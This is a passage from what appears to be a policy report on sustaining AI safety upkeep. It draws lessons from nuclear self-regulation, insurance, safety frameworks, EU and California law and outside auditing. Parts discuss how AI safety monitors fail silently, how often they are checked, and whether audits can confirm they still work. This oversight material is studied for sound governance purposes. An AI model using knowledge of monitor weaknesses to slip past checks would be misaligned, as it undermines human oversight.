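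Other industries have done worse with self-policing. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for drilling while lobbying against safety rules, and one industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns misjudged the housing market.

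Like nuclear operators, AI developers share a reputation, so they have a reason to police one another. But most electric utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and could lend each other engineers without helping a rival. OpenAI would be reluctant to let Google's engineers spend two weeks studying its systems, and competition law could also hinder such visits.

### A federal rule about maintenance

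In 1991 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a maintenance rule that took effect in 1996. Plant operators must set goals for the reliability of safety equipment, measure performance against them and take corrective action when equipment falls short. They can skip this monitoring where they have shown that preventive maintenance keeps equipment reliable. They must also review the whole programme at least every two years.

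The rule judges maintenance by the condition of the equipment, so an operator can't satisfy it just by spending more hours or filing more forms. It also requires operators to weigh the failures that maintenance prevents against the time that equipment spends out of service for maintenance. For a device that can fail without anyone noticing, a standard approximation is

share of time not working = T ÷ 2M + d ÷ T,

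where T is the number of days between checks, M is the average number of days before a hidden failure, and d is how long each check takes the device out of service, in days.

A regulator who simply demands more checks could make a safety monitor less reliable. Suppose an AI developer's monitor fails silently once every 200 days on average, and each check takes it offline for an hour. With monthly checks, the monitor is down about 7.6% of the time, mostly because failures go unnoticed until the next check. Daily checks reduce this to 4.4%, most of which is time spent on the checks themselves. Checking every four days minimizes downtime, at about 2%.

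### Whether the plants became safer

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied unplanned shutdowns at 47 American nuclear plants from 1976 to 1991. Most of these shutdowns begin with a scram, in which control rods drop rapidly into the reactor core to stop the reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment, and a second fault can then make the first one worse. Fewer unplanned shutdowns therefore suggest a safer plant, though they don't directly measure the risk of a meltdown.

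The study modelled the risk of an unplanned shutdown at time t in a period of operation as

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(a + bx).

Here h₀(t) is a pattern common to all plants, a depends on the plant and the period, and x covers other factors such as the time since refuelling. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%) in 1986–91. The risk fell significantly at 27 plants and rose significantly at none. The plants that had been worst improved most, but neither Peach Bottom reactor improved significantly over the whole period.

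INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the study can't show how much because every plant faced both INPO and the NRC, leaving no comparison group. The NRC also increased its inspections, required changes to control rooms and kept several plants shut for years. Utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The maintenance rule took effect too late to explain these results, although some utilities may have started preparing after the NRC proposed it in 1988.

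Profit is another possible explanation for later improvements. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies whose electricity prices were no longer regulated. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at plants that were sold with changes at the others and found that safety improved after a sale. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014) argues that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents, presumably because a plant can't sell electricity while it is shut. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected several problems in this kind of research and found much smaller and less significant effects.

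NEI, the industry's trade body, gives a broader explanation in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), crediting the utilities' own culture, the NRC, INPO and a greater focus on the largest risks. In its 2026 assessments, the NRC placed no reactor in the worst three of its five performance categories. Outside pressure probably helped, but nobody has separated the effect of peer inspection from that of a regulator that can close a plant.

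Offshore drilling is a useful comparison because many of the same companies work under different regulators. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation. The gap is hard to explain by the inherent danger of drilling, though differences in working conditions may account for part of it.

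### When insurance makes prevention pay

Insurance can weaken prevention, because a company has less to lose when someone else pays for its accidents. Suppose an accident would cost a company L and its insurer would cover a share q. A repair that lowers the probability of the accident by Δp is worth this much to the company:

Δp × (1 − q) × L + reduction in premium.

In the first section's example, an engineer-month costing $50,000 could save the company an expected $80,000. If insurance covers 75% of the loss and the premium is fixed, the same work saves the company only $20,000, so it would not pay for the work. If the insurer inspects the work and lowers the premium by the $60,000 it expects to save, the company's expected saving returns to $80,000. The premium is lower even in a year when there would have been no accident without the repair, so the manager who paid for it can point to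 a $60,000 saving.

Insurers don't always inspect carefully. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, cites studies suggesting that insuring small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it, while insuring catastrophic spills tended to reduce harm. Insurers also do better when they specialise, when their customers own them, and when they insure a few large risks instead of many small ones. They struggle when harm appears decades later or when legal work can reduce claims more cheaply than safety engineering. Three Mile Island had liability insurance before its accident, so insurance alone was not enough to prevent it.

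The table compares Trout's conditions with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

| What helps insurers reduce harm | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Companies would otherwise take too little care | Probably, because of competition and the rarity of the worst accidents |
| Large policies that cover catastrophes | Mostly not, since existing policies have low limits and many exclusions |
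| A specialised insurer that its customers own | Not yet |
| Clear, strict liability | No, because courts have decided few relevant cases |
| Stable technology with a record of past losses | No |

Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost a developer about 6–10% of the limit each year, and few would offer much more than $500 million. Trout therefore wants a law requiring the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Developers could not meet this requirement through subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. The proposal would encourage them to form a jointly owned insurer like NEIL, and if they didn't, the government could make ordinary insurers pool the risk.

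The proposal would reward upkeep only if the insurer could see it. Trout concedes that insurers may have to base premiums on rough measures, such as the size of the business. Such premiums would affect how widely a developer deployed its models more than how carefully it deployed them. An insurer could also refuse to cover a company that lacks certain protections, as some cyber insurers do. That would help with protections that are easy to verify, but an insurer needs regular inspections to know whether a monitor installed last year still works.

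NEIL also has an advantage that an AI insurer would lack, because a nuclear accident can destroy the owner's reactor, and even a selfish owner wants to prevent that. An AI agent can cause enormous damage elsewhere without damaging its developer's computers. Unless the law makes the developer compensate the people harmed, the developer may have little loss to insure.

### What companies promise in writing

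Laws on frontier AI often rely on companies' own safety frameworks, their written plans for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary detail. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, covering how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores.

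Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Nvidia did best, with 75%, for promising to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work and hold regular safety drills. The best score for checking whether safeguards remain effective, which bears more directly on upkeep, was 43%, and six companies scored 10% or lower.

These scores rate what companies write, which may differ from what they do. xAI received 50% on risk culture partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments. Yet Stelling and colleagues report that the company released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share evaluation results. Other companies may do good work that they never describe. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third in its ratings.

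A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A good lawyer could write most of those commitments without anyone repairing any tests.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training or releasing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace. It also said that no single company could achieve some of the strongest protections, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. The new version relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

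Critics replied that a promise to stop is useful only when stopping requires a sacrifice. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and the promise was meant to withstand it, so its arrival was a poor reason to drop the promise. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment triggering an alarm.

The critics are right that outsiders could not rely on the promise, since Anthropic could rewrite it without penalty. But nine months later, the company delayed training its next model even though the old rule was no longer in place. The delay is some evidence of good faith, but Anthropic chose its timing and length.

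Anthropic's revision may even have helped routine safety work. The old promise concerned a dramatic decision that might never come, while the risk reports have disclosed ordinary weaknesses, such as sparse monitoring of some internal traffic. Anthropic also explained its changes at length, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear explanation. They found, for example, that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several places.

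### Rules in Europe and California

AI developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, management must oversee whether the people responsible for managing severe risks have enough staff, money and computing power. Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, independence for staff who assess risks, and anonymous surveys of whether people feel able to raise concerns.

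These provisions could affect budgets and promotion, but the code does not specify how much computing power is enough. Officials will learn little about upkeep from the company's description of its resources alone, but they may learn a great deal by asking for records of computing jobs that safety teams requested and managers refused. The AI Act gives officials some leverage by allowing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

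California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers both internal use of their models and public releases. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every eleven minutes, so the fine is probably less of a deterrent than the publicity.

The law can also discourage specific promises. A developer that promises to test its monitors every week breaks that promise if it misses a week, so it has a reason to promise tests "as appropriate" instead, which it will almost never fail to do. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may do more to keep safeguards working, since staff often know which ones have stopped. However, it applies to serious dangers and violations of the law, and few broken tests will clearly qualify.

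### Auditors and safety teams under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The dates implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards are settled.

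A company can create a safety team by renaming one it already has. Whether the team does more preventive work depends on its hours, its computing power and its authority to delay a launch. The standards could require companies to report all three.

Auditors may also check only documents. In its previous policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could therefore confirm that staff had followed the procedure for checking a monitor without finding out whether the monitor worked.

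Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and recommend that the leading developers reach the second soon. At the first level, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. The top two levels would let auditors rule out increasingly serious deception by the company, but the methods for them don't exist yet.

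Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the system changes, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. INPO can visit a site every two years because a reactor changes slowly. An AI auditor would need automatic checks for changes in settings, a new review after each major release or incident, and an occasional longer review of management. An auditor that wants next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient, so they want companies to disclose financial ties and researchers to look for other ways to pay auditors.

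### The California lawsuit and the federal inquiry

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit can affect safety upkeep more directly than a framework can, because the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and ask who saw each warning. That prospect may lead managers to take the next alert more seriously, but it may also lead staff to put fewer warnings in writing.

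American courts sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. This report uses the same test for undervalued work. Trout notes that, in practice, negligence cases often depend on what the rest of the industry does. If no developer monitored its hacking tests, each could argue that this was normal. Strict liability would remove that defence, because a company would have to pay for the harm it caused however careful it had been.

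The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency can act against deceptive practices, such as advertising a safeguard that doesn't run. A company can reduce that risk by maintaining the safeguard or by no longer mentioning it. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, regardless of what a company promised, but it would generally have to show substantial harm to consumers.

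Neither case has produced a judgment, and a court can take years to reach one. Until then, the cases are most likely to affect upkeep by requiring executives to answer questions about it under oath.

### When compliance takes time from prevention

The more time staff spend proving that their tests work, the less they have to repair them. Jack Devanney calls INPO a bloated monopoly obsessed with paperwork and says that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. The oil spill commission says that INPO discourages box-ticking and doesn't write its reports as checklists. Both descriptions could be accurate, because plant staff may spend weeks preparing for a visit even if the inspectors dislike paperwork.

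How much output a team loses to paperwork depends heavily on which work the paperwork replaces. In the earlier example, each member of a safety-test team spent 30 hours a week producing results and 10 on upkeep. Suppose new rules require two hours of paperwork a week. If those hours come from production, weekly output falls from 30 to 28. If they come from upkeep, output stays at 30 at first, but process capability gradually declines to 0.8, which lowers output to 24. A manager with a deadline will be tempted to take the hours from upkeep.

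Some paperwork does prevent problems, however. An engineer who has to sign a list of accounts with access to model weights may notice one that nobody needs any more, and a required review might have caught the outdated agent instructions at Anthropic.

Regulators can reduce the waste by accepting records that the work already produces, such as the dated results of a seeded test, instead of asking for a separate report. They can also share evidence and coordinate visits, as INPO does with the NRC. They should ask companies how many hours safety staff spend on each requirement and what fixes it led to. If a form takes hundreds of hours a year and has never led to a fix, the regulator should drop it.
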